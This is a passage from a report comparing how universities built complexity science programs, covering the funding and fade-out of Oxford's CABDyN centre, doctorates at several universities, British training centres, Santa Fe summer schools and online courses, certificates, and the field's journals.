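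None of the money it reported was permanent. The table shows some of the main items from the CABDyN Complexity Centre's *Current Grants*.

| Source | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UK engineering research council | Setting up the research group | July–December 2003 |
| Oxford's Research Development Fund | Keeping the group going between grants | February–July 2004 |
| The same fund, with contributions from the business school | Developing the group | January 2005–December 2006 |
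| European Commission | Measuring and modeling networks, with five European partners | February 2005–May 2008 |
| UK engineering research council | Modeling how social and economic networks change | April 2008–March 2011 |
| Oxford's Institute for Science, Innovation and Society | The seminar series | August 2008–July 2011 |
| European Commission | Studying social behavior through phones and the internet | October 2009–September 2012 |

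The center's operating funding had gaps almost from the beginning. The first grant ended in December 2003, and bridge funding started in February 2004. That ran out at the end of July, five months before the next award. Even the seminar series, normally a center's cheapest activity, depended on a three-year grant.

CABDyN was nevertheless good at winning projects. It coordinated the first European network project in the table, and a Finnish university paid for a junior research fellowship and a doctoral student at Oxford. It also joined a £3.2 million project, led by BT, to make vital national systems such as communications more resilient. But project funding usually pays people to answer a particular question, and seldom pays for someone to organize a university-wide community after the project ends.

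The CABDyN Complexity Centre's membership list has a long section of former members, many of whom left for permanent posts at other universities. Iain Couzin, who studies the collective movement of animals, had moved to Princeton, and Neil Johnson had become a professor of physics in Miami. Others had gone into business. CABDyN trained researchers well, but unlike Michigan it had few permanent posts with which to keep them.

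### What became of Oxford's center

No one seems to have announced that CABDyN had closed. The latest dated item on its front page, from June 12, 2015, congratulated a member on a job at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The page also advertised a talk by Newman on "Thursday 21st January", which fits 2016 but also 2010. The Saïd Business School's *Felix Reed-Tsochas* profile still describes him as a founding co-director, but it presents research projects from the early 2010s as current, so it is weak evidence that the center is operating. CABDyN most likely became inactive in 2016 or soon after, without a formal decision to end it.

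By then, part of its work had moved to a better-funded center. At a conference in Berlin in 2012, the financier George Soros announced a new research center at Oxford, a collaboration between the university's Oxford Martin School and the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), which Soros had founded. The Santa Fe Institute reported that one of its professors, J. Doyne Farmer, would lead the new center's program in complexity economics, which studies economies as complex systems. INET Oxford began with more than 40 academics and built on research already under way at the Oxford Martin School.

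The two groups overlapped from the start. Reed-Tsochas co-directed INET Oxford's complexity program while still co-directing CABDyN. CABDyN's membership list shows three of its research fellows, Daniel Fricke, Omar Guerrero and Hyejin Youn, working in the INET program. Its front page also pointed visitors to INET Oxford's seminars. Research on markets and financial networks therefore moved to INET Oxford, or at least came to be based there, along with several of the researchers and probably much of the seminar audience.

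The program has outlasted CABDyN. In 2024, INET Oxford organized events on complexity in economics and on whether electric vehicles had reached a tipping point, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Doyne Farmer* page of talks.

Farmer now has a chair in complex systems science, named after the investment firm Baillie Gifford, at Oxford's Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment. According to the school's *Prof J. Doyne Farmer*, he holds it together with his position at INET Oxford. Oxford Networks for the Environment's *INET Complexity Economics* instead calls him Baillie Gifford Professor of Mathematics, which suggests that the chair was once in the mathematics department. Farmer came to Oxford from Santa Fe and does not appear among CABDyN's members. There's no sign that the Smith School took over any of CABDyN's work.

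CABDyN's biologists had no such obvious successor to join. They studied subjects such as locust swarms and the networks that fungi build as they search for food, and a program in economics had little reason to organize seminars for them. They kept their posts in departments such as plant sciences and could continue their research, but they probably lost a regular occasion to compare their networks with those of sociologists and statisticians, which had been CABDyN's original purpose.

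Reed-Tsochas designed an elective on managing complexity for business students and taught network methods to doctoral students across the social sciences. The business school and the university's Social Sciences Division could continue both courses without CABDyN.

### Why the three fared differently

The main differences between the centers are as follows.

| | Michigan | Northwestern | Oxford (CABDyN) |
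|---|---|---|---|
| Host | College of Literature, Science, and the Arts, since 2005 | Engineering and business schools jointly, since about 2010 | Business school |
| Money | Shares of professors' posts in the college; outside hiring programs and grants | Grants, with administration by two schools; a related $25 million gift went to the business school | Fixed-term grants, with some help from the university and business school |
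| Posts | Professors with tenure in complex systems, plus affiliates | Postdoctoral researchers; departments employ the professors | Mostly research fellows; departments employed the professors |
| Teaching | A minor and a graduate certificate | Courses that members teach | A business elective and a doctoral course in network methods, both taught by a co-director |
| Dependence on particular people | Fairly low: younger professors have tenured posts | Moderate: four engineers have taken turns, but one business professor has stayed throughout | High: both directors were in one school, and one also helped run INET Oxford's program |
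| State in late 2026 | Active and recruiting | Active, with weekly talks | No visible activity since about 2016 |

Michigan's posts and teaching make its center the most secure of the three. If LSA closed it, the college would have to move the tenured fractions of several professors' appointments to other units and decide what to do about students partway through a minor, which is much harder than canceling a seminar series. The posts are also permanent, so the college can expect to have complexity scientists long after the present director leaves.

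But NICO has lasted 22 years without tenured posts, so they can't be essential for survival. It has few fixed costs, and two schools have a reason to keep it. When an engineer steps down as co-director, McCormick can supply another from a dozen members. CABDyN also had two directors and many capable members in other departments, but both directors worked at the business school. No second school had formally taken responsibility for the center, so it was no one's job to keep it going when the business school's complexity researchers became busy elsewhere.

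The type of funding probably mattered too. CABDyN's recorded funding was for fixed terms, and most of the grants it listed had ended by the time INET Oxford opened. NICO also depends on grants for research, but two permanent schools administer it. Neither school has published what it pays toward NICO's running costs, so the difference in funding may be smaller than it looks.

The arrival of a wealthier institute is the hardest of these factors to judge. INET Oxford offered CABDyN's economists and network scientists more money and a clearer subject, and they would have had little reason to maintain two seminar series for the same audience. They may have seen the change as a promotion. Northwestern now has a similar arrangement, with the wealthy Ryan Institute in the business school sharing a co-director with the older NICO. The engineering school's share in NICO gives it some protection that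 CABDyN lacked. But it is early to compare them, since CABDyN was still posting news three years after INET Oxford was announced, and the Ryan Institute only reached that point in September 2026.

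## Where did the field get schools or doctorates of its own?

Students at Michigan, Northwestern and Oxford could work on complex systems but generally took their doctorates in other subjects. A few universities created doctorates in complex systems or a closely related subject. Li Vigni found such doctorates rare and master's degrees slightly more common. The main examples outside Britain follow.

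| University | Doctorate | Who employs the professors | Known size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Complex systems and data science | Unclear; the program sits in the engineering and mathematics college | Six new students in one year |
| Northeastern | Network science | Probably the five colleges that share the program | Unclear |
| Florida Atlantic | Complex systems and brain sciences | The center, jointly with psychology in at least two cases | At least three doctorates between late 2024 and early 2026 |
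| Arizona State | Complex adaptive systems science | The school employs at least some | Unclear |
| Beijing Normal | Systems science | The school | 5 doctorates, 12 research master's degrees and 31 bachelor's degrees in 2014 |

These programs look small, though the figures are rough. Vermont's comes from *Program in Complex Systems and Data Science*, an entry in Peterson's, a commercial directory. The entry gives no year and combines the master's degree with the doctorate. It also lists 26 applicants and 19 admissions. The Beijing figures are more than ten years old.

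### Vermont and Northeastern

The University of Vermont opened its complex systems center in 2006, then added a graduate certificate in 2008, a master's degree in 2015 and finally a doctorate. This order let the university test demand with a few courses before committing to supervise students for several years.

Peter Dodds, who joined the University of Vermont's engineering and mathematics college in 2006, helped develop the center. He recalls in the university's *Exploring Complex Systems in a Complicated, Data-Driven World* that hardly anyone used the term "data science" at the time. Both of the center's degrees now have the term in their titles, and the university expects graduates to work as data scientists in government, the military, journalism, professional sports and business. The center has since become the Vermont Complex Systems Institute.

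Northeastern University announced its doctorate in network science in 2013, in *Nation's 1st Network Science PhD Program*. According to Northeastern Global News, it did not launch its Network Science Institute until November 2015. No single founder stands out. The professors include Albert-László Barabási and Alessandro Vespignani, two physicists whose work helped start the network science boom of the early 2000s.

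Five colleges jointly run Northeastern University's doctorate in network science, according to *Network Science, PhD (Boston)*. Each student has a home college and follows its rules on matters such as the format of the dissertation. All students in Boston take a common set of network science courses, but *Network Science, MS (Boston)* lists several of them under physics codes. The physics department therefore seems to control part of the required teaching, even though the degree is in network science.

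The program has also spread beyond Boston. The Network Science Institute's *Doctoral Program* describes one route in Portland, Maine, and another in London. London students join a specific research project for three and a half years and take few courses, so they get the same degree with much less of the common training.

### Florida Atlantic

The neuroscientist Scott Kelso founded Florida Atlantic University's complex systems center in 1985 and was on a doctoral student's committee there as recently as 2025. The university's *Center for Complex Systems* describes the center as a research and academic unit of the college of science. Two former directors, Steven Bressler and Gary Perry, were professors in both the center and the psychology department, an arrangement much like Michigan's joint appointments.

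The center still produces doctorates and has a new executive director, Luc Wille. But some of its recent students came through a training program that the university's brain institute set up in 2019. The program brings in students the center might struggle to recruit alone, and probably shifts its doctorate toward neuroscience. One recent thesis was about two small regions of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals.

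Other theses have been broader. In March 2026 Stephen Hoover defended one on alignment failures in learning algorithms, cases where a system pursues something other than what its designers wanted. One of his supervisors was a biologist, and his committee included a philosopher and a psychologist. Hoover had entered through the neuroscience program, which evidently leaves room for other subjects.

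### From a consortium to a school at Arizona State

Arizona State began with the usual arrangement of centers and affiliates. ASU News' *Consortium takes lead to advance emerging science* reported that three centers in the College of Liberal Arts and Sciences had formed a Consortium for Biosocial Complex Systems, with 23 core and 53 affiliated faculty. One center studied institutions, one did mathematical modeling, and one worked on social dynamics. The report is undated, but it includes a video message from the political economist Elinor Ostrom as a Nobel laureate, so it dates from between her prize in 2009 and her death in 2012.

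The consortium's director, Sander van der Leeuw, also ran the university's School of Human Evolution and Social Change. Like him, most leaders of complexity centers had a main job outside the center.

The university then partnered with the Santa Fe Institute, and in 2015 they opened a joint center, which became one of four under a larger Biosocial Complexity Initiative, according to vLex's *This research is complex*. The School of Complex Adaptive Systems followed around 2020. The oldest news under its name, in ASU News' *School of Complex Adaptive Systems*, is from September of that year and covers the launch of the university's Global Futures Laboratory. The school is now part of the College of Global Futures, so the university moved complexity science from the liberal arts college to a new one. It was evidently reorganizing research on the future of the planet at the time, and this may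 have mattered more than any decision about complexity science in particular.

As a school, it can employ people directly. Daniels, a theoretical physicist by training, has been an assistant professor there since 2023. Arizona State University's *Complex Adaptive Systems Science (PHD)* lists twelve people for the doctorate: four senior professors, four assistant professors, three research professors and a research scientist. One senior professor, Michael Barton, is an anthropologist who helped run a center in the original consortium.

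The school still depends heavily on people in other units. Arizona State University's *Complex Adaptive Systems Science, PhD* claims more than 100 participating faculty from over ten academic units, up from 76 in the consortium. The network of affiliates now also has a small core of professors who can put the school first.

The doctorate also gives students a fairly free choice of courses. Of its 84 credits, 24 come from research and a dissertation, and only six come from required courses in complex adaptive systems. Another six come from a focus area and 48 from electives, so students can specialize in one science or learn to connect several.

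Arizona State also lets students add complexity science to other doctorates, such as sustainability. The university's *Environmental Social Science (Complex Adaptive Systems Science) (PHD)* lists 27 faculty for one such combination, more than twice as many as the school's own degree has. Students worried about how employers will interpret "complex adaptive systems" can get much of the training under a more familiar name.

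### An official subject in China

Beijing Normal University went further than any of the American universities, largely because the Chinese state recognizes the subject. In the early 1980s, four of its scholars earned doctorates in Brussels with Ilya Prigogine, who studied how order arises in systems far from equilibrium. According to the university's *The School of Systems Science*, they brought his ideas home, and the university started an undergraduate program in 1985 with the support of Qian Xuesen, who had led China's early missile program. It gained the right to award doctorates in the subject in 1990 and opened its School of Systems Science in 2013.

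The official subject is "systems science", which is broader than complexity science and includes areas such as control theory. But Beijing Normal's students can work on emergence, self-organization and the structure of networks, so its version is close to what the Santa Fe Institute does.

Beijing Normal University's *系统科学学院十三五建设规划* (2015), the development plan of its School of Systems Science for 2016 to 2020, describes China's official recognition of systems science as a unique advantage for complexity research. China ranks the field as a main subject within the natural sciences, while Europe and the United States do not. Chinese universities can get approval to award degrees in it, and the education ministry compares their programs in national assessments.

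The national standard that the plan cites also requires each branch of a recognized subject to have at least three research directions, with two or three professors leading each. For the two branches the plan discusses, that means 12 to 18 professors. In April 2013 the school had eight professors among its 18 teaching and research staff. The plan aimed to increase the staff to about 35 by 2020 and 45 by 2030.

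The plan lists complaints that would be familiar at an ordinary complexity center. Laboratories and offices were too small, there were too few leading researchers, and uniform national measures of research quality did not suit a new subject that crosses disciplines. Evidently, other scientists can still set the standards even when the field has its own school.

Beijing Normal also has competitors, which is unusual in this field. Beijing Jiaotong University overtook it in a national assessment in 2009, when East China Normal University was one point behind. Beijing Jiaotong's brochure for applicants, *北京交通大学系统科学学院2025年研究生招生宣传手册* (2025), lists 107 doctoral and 61 master's students in its systems science school, which makes it by far the largest program of known size in this comparison. The program is also more specialized, since the university's *北京交通大学系统科学一级学科信息发布* (2024) bases the subject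 on transport systems and their planning and control.

China comes closest to meeting Stephen Turner's definition of a discipline because several of its universities award doctorates in the same subject, systems science. But this holds only if people with that doctorate also fill the academic posts in the programs that award it. Beijing Normal says it prepares doctoral students for university teaching, among other careers, but it is unclear how many of its professors have a doctorate in systems science.

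### The British doctoral training centers

British universities used grants from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) to train many complexity scientists quickly in doctoral training centers. Students at a center start together, typically take a year of common courses, and then spend about three years on research with supervisors from ordinary departments. Each grant pays for a set number of yearly intakes. The three main centers in complexity science all stopped recruiting.

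| University | Students in complexity science | Later program | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | First intake in 2007 | Data-driven engineering and sciences, with no stated link to the complexity center | Complexity center's web pages archived; the later program is recruiting |
| Warwick | First intake in 2007; 7 to 12 students a year | Mathematics for real-world systems | Last intake in 2024 |
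| Southampton | 68 students in five intakes, 2009–2013 | Computational modeling, with fifty students, 2015–2023 | Both programs closed |

Bristol's center had unusually wide support. The University of Bristol's *£4m continuation funding for complexity sciences* reported that sixty academics from 17 departments had offered to teach or supervise its students, and the philosophy department taught a course on the foundations of the subject. The EPSRC renewed the grant with nearly £4 million, which kept the program going for several more years, but despite this support it did not become permanent.

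Bristol's newer program offers students full funding and a year of team-based training (University of Bristol, *Eight new scholarships for September 2026 entry*, 2025). In return, they help teach master's students in data science and other subjects. The university has not said where the money comes from, but if master's fees help pay for the scholarships, the program may depend less on a single research council decision.

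Warwick replaced its complexity program with one that combined complexity with systems biology and epidemiology. The record of the program's second grant, from UKRI, helps explain why the word "complexity" disappeared from the title. The proposal was written for a funding call that listed "Mathematical and Computational Modelling" as a priority area, so applicants had good reason to describe their work in those terms, whatever they thought of the older label.

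UKRI lists 56 students who started under that grant from 2019 to 2024. Six left within sixteen months. If the rest finish, the grant will have produced fifty doctorates, the minimum promised in the proposal. The intake fell from twelve in 2023 to four in 2024 and then stopped. Students already in the program could continue, and the last are due to finish in 2028.

Southampton's institute had more money at the start. The EPSRC gave £6 million, and the university and its partners matched it, according to the University of Southampton's *Research Group* page. The first intake had 19 students and the fifth had 11. The university then won funding for a center in computational modeling, which its *About NGCM* page says is also closed to new students.

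These programs ended because they had no lasting source of money for new students. British universities can award a doctorate in almost any subject they can supervise, so supervisors could still take on doctoral students one at a time, but without the common first year or the cohort.

### Master's degrees

Master's programs are easier to start, since they are short and many of their students pay fees. Li Vigni also found them closer to SFI's own set of methods, although none covers every specialty in the field. The main ones at these universities are:

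- **Vermont:** a master's in complex systems and data science, which the university's undergraduates can combine with a bachelor's degree in five years.
- **Beijing Normal:** a research degree in systems science, alongside a professional degree in project management.
- **Warwick:** a European master's in complex systems science, shared from 2010 with the École Polytechnique in France and two universities in Gothenburg, Sweden, according to the University of Warwick's *About the Centre for Complexity Science*. The Warwick center no longer admits students.
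- **Northeastern:** a master's in network science, only for doctoral students who arrive without an advanced degree.

### Did having a degree help?

The American programs and the large Chinese school at Jiaotong were still training students in 2025 or 2026, while the British complexity programs had closed. Regular funding explains this difference better than having a school or doctorate does, since the British programs also awarded doctorates and Northwestern's institute has lasted 22 years without a degree of its own. The comparison may also miss programs that failed early, because a doctorate that closed after a few years in the 1990s would be hard to find today.

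The best evidence on jobs comes from the University of Warwick, whose *Alumni* page gives a destination for 52 people who earned doctorates between 2019 and 2026, nearly all in mathematics for real-world systems. Of these, 29 went to universities, including 13 to Warwick. Most of the 29 became postdoctoral researchers or research assistants, and only one is listed as a lecturer. The other 23 went mainly to companies, public agencies and research institutes, to work on subjects such as energy, finance and public health.

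That is a respectable record, but it doesn't show that the program placed people better than an ordinary mathematics department would have. Many of the entries seem to be first jobs, so we can't tell much from them about who eventually got a permanent post. The older complexity program has at least one clear academic success. Paul Chleboun, who finished in 2012, became an associate professor of statistics at Oxford, according to the University of Warwick's *Our alumni*.

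According to Beijing Normal's plan, all of its systems science graduates found work in 2013 and 2014, but the plan doesn't specify what kind. Southampton's website quotes former students who became a simulation consultant, a machine learning researcher and a vice president for AI, but a university picks its happiest graduates for such a page. There is too little public information about the American programs to say how their graduates do.

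There is better evidence that these programs narrowed the subject. Northeastern teaches networks, Florida Atlantic emphasizes the brain, and Jiaotong concentrates on transport. Vermont is harder to judge because it added data science to its title but still accepts work on natural, artificial and social systems.

A narrower subject makes it easier to agree on what every student should know. At Northeastern University, core courses in network science make up half of the minimum 40 hours of coursework listed in the catalog. At Arizona State, the required courses in complex adaptive systems make up a tenth of the coursework. A Northeastern graduate can therefore tell an employer fairly precisely what the degree involves, while two Arizona State graduates may have little training in common.

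Creating a degree may have pushed some of these universities to narrow the subject, as Warwick's funding call did, or groups that already had a narrow subject may have found it easier to get a degree approved. Northeastern's network scientists shared methods and well-known results before they had a doctorate, so the narrowing probably came first there.

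## How are people trained in a field without departments?

Since degrees in complexity science are rare, most complexity scientists take a degree in another subject and add training in complex systems through a summer school, an online course, a graduate certificate or an undergraduate minor. The best-known of these programs is the Complex Systems Summer School, which SFI started in 1988.

### The summer school in Santa Fe

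The Santa Fe Institute's summer school takes about 50 people a year. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers, professors and professionals from any discipline can apply, including artists and humanities scholars whose work relates to complex systems. According to the institute's *Complex Systems Summer School*, applicants submit a résumé, a statement of up to two pages about their interests, and letters from a supervisor and a collaborator. Many participants have little training in mathematics, and the institute doesn't expect anyone to master every topic.

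The 2026 school ran from June 9 to July 1, about a week less than in earlier years. Participants spend the first few days explaining what they know, proposing research projects and forming groups. For the next two weeks they attend lectures and smaller parallel sessions, work in their groups and give one another tutorials. The speakers the Santa Fe Institute announced for 2026 included specialists in astrobiology, markets, ecological networks, and slavery and insurance. In the last few days the groups finish their projects and present them.

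Besides attending lectures, participants in the school work together on projects. A political scientist with data on trade disputes might work with a physicist who knows how to analyze networks, and each would have to learn enough of the other's subject to write a joint report. The report is due in early November, four months after the school ends, and those who complete it get a certificate. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Study Complex Behaviors Across Systems*, the projects often lead to manuscripts and longer collaborations.

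The certificate has little formal value, since the Santa Fe Institute is not accredited and grants no degrees. The institute advises foreign participants to describe the program as a "seminar series" or "scientific conference" in their visa paperwork, because the word "school" might suggest they need a student visa.

Participants from universities pay $4,500 and those from companies pay $6,000, which covers meals and a room but not travel. SFI offers partial scholarships, but only to people who have seriously tried to find money elsewhere. Many therefore turn to their own universities, and a department that sees no use in complexity science can keep a student away by declining to pay. Still, the fee is far less than the cost of a doctorate. Southampton's doctoral center received £6 million from the research council for 68 students, or about £88,000 each.

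SFI also runs a two-week workshop for ten doctoral students in the social sciences, who spend most of it learning to model what they already study. This is closer to ordinary research training than the summer school, which offers a broad overview and a chance to meet people from other fields.

### How the school set a common toolkit

Without departments, no one could require every complexity scientist to take the same courses. Li Vigni argues that the summer schools partly made up for this by helping to settle which tools a complexity scientist should know, such as agent-based models, network theory and statistical physics. They also established typical problems for the field, including financial markets, immune systems and cities.

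Parts of this toolkit have lasted. In 2016 the Santa Fe Institute taught networks, adaptation, nonlinear dynamics (the study of systems where a small change can have a disproportionate effect) and scaling theory (the study of how properties such as an animal's metabolism change with its size). The institute copied the summer school's structure for its 2024 Complexity Global School. The new school again covered networks, scaling and agent-based models, added digital humanities, and applied the methods to subjects such as inequality and climate change.

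But a few weeks of lectures can't train students as fully as a series of required courses does. The certificate depends on a group report, and members can contribute very different skills to it. A biologist can finish the school knowing what an agent-based model is for without being able to build a good one. The school probably gave the field a common vocabulary more than a common set of skills.

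SFI soon took the format elsewhere. It held a winter school in Tucson, Arizona, in January 1992, and in the early 2000s its academic affairs department aimed to expand the institute's influence abroad. From 2006 to 2008, Dave Feldman, a professor of physics and mathematics at the College of the Atlantic in Maine, co-directed a Beijing version that shared the Santa Fe school's name. He had worked on the Santa Fe school since 2004 and has directed it since 2017.

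SFI's approach also inspired a one-week summer school that the Barcelona School of Economics (BSE) scheduled for July 2026, according to BSE's *Complexity in Economic and Social Systems* (2026). The program includes lectures and coding sessions, and covers topics such as financial crises and urban growth.

The summer school has also supplied some of SFI's staff. Paul Hooper, the institute's director of education in 2018, had attended the school as a student, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *The 2018 SFI Alumni Fiesta* (2018). Departments also train their future staff in much the same way, though on a far larger scale.

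### What free online courses changed

The Santa Fe Institute launched its first online course, Introduction to Complexity, in January 2013. The course lasted 16 weeks and had no fee or prerequisites. Before the launch, the institute reported that many people around the world, including some who could not travel to its events, had told the instructor, Melanie Mitchell, that they wanted an online course.

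Nearly 7,100 people enrolled in the Santa Fe Institute's online course in complexity and about 1,200 finished it, according to the institute's *Q&A with Melanie Mitchell on SFI's massive open online course in complexity* (2013). Roughly as many people completed the course in a few months as attended the institute's summer school between 1988 and 2010.

Later sessions had lower completion rates. In fall 2014, 427 of 4,275 students, or 10%, earned a certificate. The Santa Fe Institute considers such rates a bit misleading, because many people enroll just to see what the course is like. After five sessions, with a sixth under way, the institute put total enrollment at about 27,000 and average completion at 13.1%.

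By March 2026 the course had reached 60,000 people in more than 165 countries, according to Complexity Explorer's *Reflecting on Intro to Complexity* (2026). If 10% to 13% of them finished, 6,000 to 8,000 people have completed the course, several times as many as have attended the summer school.

The online courses mainly helped people whose universities had no complexity center and no money to send them to Santa Fe. Students can take them without a department's permission, and volunteers translate some of the material. But watching lectures at home is a poor substitute for working with strangers from other fields for three weeks. SFI seems to treat the courses and the summer school as complementary, since it points applicants to the website if they want to prepare in linear algebra, differential equations or nonlinear dynamics.

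### How a graduate certificate works

A certificate requires much more coursework than a summer school, and a university awards it. Michigan announced its graduate certificate in complex systems in January 1996 and opened it that fall, three years before the university had a center for the subject. In *Graduate Certificate Program in Complex Systems starts this fall* (Pobojewski, 1996), Robert Savit, the physicist who then directed the complex systems program, said the certificate was the first program of its kind at any university. Its aim was to let students from different fields use complex systems methods in their own research, and Michigan still describes it in almost the same words.

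The certificate now requires five courses worth 15 to 19 credits, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Graduate certificates*. Students usually complete at least one term of a graduate degree before applying. They need at least a B average and have four years to finish, according to the Rackham Graduate School's *Rackham Certificate Program Information*. Credits from other universities don't count.

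Some courses may count toward both the certificate and a master's degree. Rackham's rules cap the overlap at one-sixth of the master's credits or half of the certificate's credits, whichever is lower. For a student who takes five three-credit certificate courses alongside a hypothetical 36-credit master's degree, those limits are six credits and seven and a half, so two courses can count twice. The other three bring the student's total to 45 credits.

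The University of Michigan's *Complex Systems Courses Offered Fall 2025* lists eight courses, six of them at the 400 or 500 level, which is advanced enough for graduate students. Adaptive systems and nonlinear dynamics were already part of the plan in 1996, while the course on social and technological networks is newer. Most courses have no prerequisites, which makes them accessible to students from fields such as public health or political science. According to the university, the center's participating faculty come from nearly every college, so it can also find teachers with varied backgrounds.

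Students must apply to graduate from the certificate program, much as they would for a degree. Rackham calls the certificate a "non-degree credential" but doesn't specify in its rules how it appears on the transcript. Michigan does specify that undergraduate minors appear on the transcript but not on the diploma.

The University of Vermont offers a certificate of about the same size, but with a different purpose.

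| | Michigan | Vermont |
|---|---|---|
| Coursework | Five courses, 15–19 credits | Five courses, 15 credits |
| Preparation | Most of the center's courses have no prerequisites | Calculus, probability and statistics, and programming |
| Students | Mainly Michigan graduate students, plus a select number of outsiders | Vermont graduate students, or anyone qualified who has a bachelor's degree |
| Minimum average | B | B |
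| Use toward a degree | Limited overlap with a master's degree | People who earn it on its own may later transfer the credits into a graduate degree |

Michigan's certificate broadens a degree in another subject. Vermont's, which the university calls a "booster pack", can do the same or be a first step toward the university's own master's degree in complex systems and data science. Vermont's requirements in mathematics and programming ensure that students start with similar skills. Michigan's certificate is probably easier for a historian or lawyer to try, but its teachers can't assume as much knowledge of mathematics and programming.

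Certificates can be even smaller. Binghamton University's Advanced Graduate Certificate Program in Complex Systems Science and Engineering requires four courses and at least 11 credits, including a one-credit seminar that students take twice.

### A federal grant and an undergraduate minor

Michigan built much of its undergraduate teaching on a grant for graduate students. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for doctoral training across disciplines through its Integrative Graduate Education and Research Traineeship (IGERT) program, which it hoped would bring about a "cultural change in graduate education". Michigan and SFI jointly ran an IGERT project for social scientists who studied how institutions perform and how to design them, according to IGERT's *Project Profile*.

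The project supported 14 trainees in one reporting period. One of them, Aaron Bramson, was pursuing a joint doctorate in political science and philosophy. IGERT reported that he and several others spent time at SFI, where trainees could present papers and meet leading researchers. They had access to the complexity community while working toward degrees in established subjects.

Two trainees coordinated the Complex Systems Advanced Academic Workshop, a student group that invited speakers, held informal meetings and organized an event on agent-based modeling. According to IGERT's *Complex Systems Advanced Academic Workshop*, Michigan's graduate school had funded the group for six years. The group was a cheap way to give doctoral students from different departments a regular place to meet.

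In fall 2008 the center offered its first two undergraduate courses. The provost, the university's chief academic officer, provided $150,000 for the first, on applied complex systems, which attracted 28 students. Jon Zelner, an IGERT trainee, helped develop the course and was its teaching assistant. A company that sells recorded lectures then made a video based on the course and sold more than 10,000 copies, according to IGERT's *CSCS offers its first two undergraduate courses*.

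An undergraduate minor followed, with required courses in theory and modeling and a choice of electives. Early enrollment was small, with two students in the minor according to one project report and ten in its first semester according to another. Students at Michigan need at least 15 credits for a minor.

According to IGERT's *New undergraduate minor in complex systems*, LSA, the college that houses the center, approved the minor largely because of the federal project's success. The grant recipients who wrote this had good reason to credit their grant. Michigan had offered the certificate for twelve years by 2008, and the center had been part of the college since 2005, so the center might eventually have won approval for a minor without the grant. But the minor used courses that the IGERT project had developed, and the grant probably brought it forward by several years.

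In April 2026, the Center for the Study of Complex Systems website still listed the minor, the certificate and the student workshop, along with an undergraduate society. Temporary money had a more lasting effect at Michigan than in the British doctoral centers. The British grants paid for students' places, while Michigan used some of its money to develop courses, which a college can keep offering with professors it already employs.

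### Would they have done it anyway?

SFI says that roughly 4,000 people had taken part in its fellowships and in-person programs by 2018. It counted 163 people in its summer programs the following year (Santa Fe Institute, 2019). Both figures include much more than the summer school. If the school has taken 50 people a year since 2010, its total would now be around 1,800, or somewhat fewer if it missed any years during the pandemic.

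The effect of the training is harder to establish. The Santa Fe Institute claims on its *SFI Alumni Community* page that former participants "go on to make critical advances", and supports this with profiles of selected people. The institute held a reunion in 2018, partly to assess the effect of its programs, and asked alumni to fill in a brief survey on its website. Such a survey can show what people are doing now, but those who stayed in the field are probably more likely to reply, and to travel to a reunion.

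Michigan's examples have the same weakness. Bramson accepted a teaching post at the University of Toronto's business school, and another trainee, Russell Golman, left for a postdoctoral position at Carnegie Mellon University. Daniel Kaiser, who completed the minor in 2019, began a doctorate in complex networks at Indiana University and credits the minor with changing his career plans, according to the Center for the Study of Complex Systems' *Featured CSCS Minor Alumni*. Kaiser's account is the most informative because he reports a change of direction, not just his next position, but the center chose him as one of the graduates to feature.

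Li Vigni's evidence is more independent, but he met the former summer school students at complexity institutes, where he was unlikely to find people who had attended the school and then lost interest.

The summer school's effect is hard to judge, mainly because it picks people who already care about complex systems, have two recommendations and can usually raise several thousand dollars. Many of them might have learned the same methods and found similar collaborators without going to Santa Fe.

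A lottery would settle much of this. Each year SFI could fill 40 places as usual and draw the last ten at random from 20 applicants whom its reviewers rated about equally. After nine or ten years, the draw would have admitted nearly 100 people and turned away as many. If 50% of those admitted and 30% of those turned away were still working on complex systems five years later, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

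SFI might get a rougher answer much sooner from its waiting list. If it has kept the records, it could compare the later careers of people who got a place when someone dropped out with those of people who stayed on the list. The two groups would not be perfectly alike, because SFI may offer places to the stronger candidates first.

The effect of a certificate is harder to test because students choose whether to earn one. Michigan could invite a random half of its new graduate students to an information session and check years later whether that half used complexity methods more often than the rest. But few of those invited would earn the certificate, so the study would need very many students.

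The summer school's effect on collaboration may be the easiest to measure. If an ecologist from Chile and an economist from Norway meet in a project group and publish together two years later, they probably would not have written that paper without the school. SFI posts the abstracts of its group projects online, so a researcher could count how many became papers and ask the authors whether they knew each other before attending.

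## What did journals and the Complex Systems Society add?

Summer schools and certificates taught people the methods of complexity science, but those people still needed somewhere to publish and a reason to keep meeting. The field got its first journal in 1987 and a scientific society in 2004. Disciplines normally have both, and universities don't have to create posts for either to exist.

### The first two journals

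Stephen Wolfram founded *Complex Systems* in 1987, a year after he started his center at the University of Illinois. The journal covers systems "with simple components but complex overall behavior". It is now in its 35th volume and has recently published papers on crowd disasters and cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules). It charges authors nothing, and anyone can download its archive. It also sells subscriptions, which cost institutions $324.50 a year, according to the journal's *Subscription Information*.

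The second journal, *Complexity*, came from the Santa Fe Institute and began in 1995. The computer science bibliography dblp dates its first volume to 1995–96. Li Vigni writes that members of the institute launched it with the publisher John Wiley in 1990, but cites a 1990 issue of the institute's *Bulletin* that was most likely reporting a plan.

Li Vigni considers the journal *Complexity* a failure in its early decades, at least as a way to establish the field. SFI did better with a book series, which it published with Addison-Wesley and later Oxford University Press during the institute's first fifteen to twenty years. The proceedings of its summer schools were among the best sellers.

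### Why researchers published elsewhere

Several researchers told Li Vigni that they preferred specialized journals with higher impact factors. *Complex Systems* had an impact factor of 1.2 in 2023, which means that its articles from the previous two years received roughly 1.2 citations each that year, on average.

Suppose an ecologist builds an agent-based model of a fishery and writes a paper about it. If the paper appears in an ecology journal, other people who study fisheries will probably see it, and the ecologist's department will know how hard it is to get a paper accepted there. In a complexity journal, it might appear between papers on stock markets and traffic, and the people who read those papers have little reason to cite it. The ecologist therefore sends the best work to the ecology journal, and others do the same. The complexity journal then gets weaker papers and fewer citations,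 which gives the next ecologist more reason to avoid it.

Even a well-edited complexity journal would have trouble breaking this cycle while other disciplines decide on hiring and tenure. The researchers' sense of identity also reinforced the cycle. Li Vigni found that they listed complexity second, third or fourth in their CVs, if they mentioned it at all. A European Commission official told him that some people who had moved into a new discipline avoided the term there for fear of giving offense.

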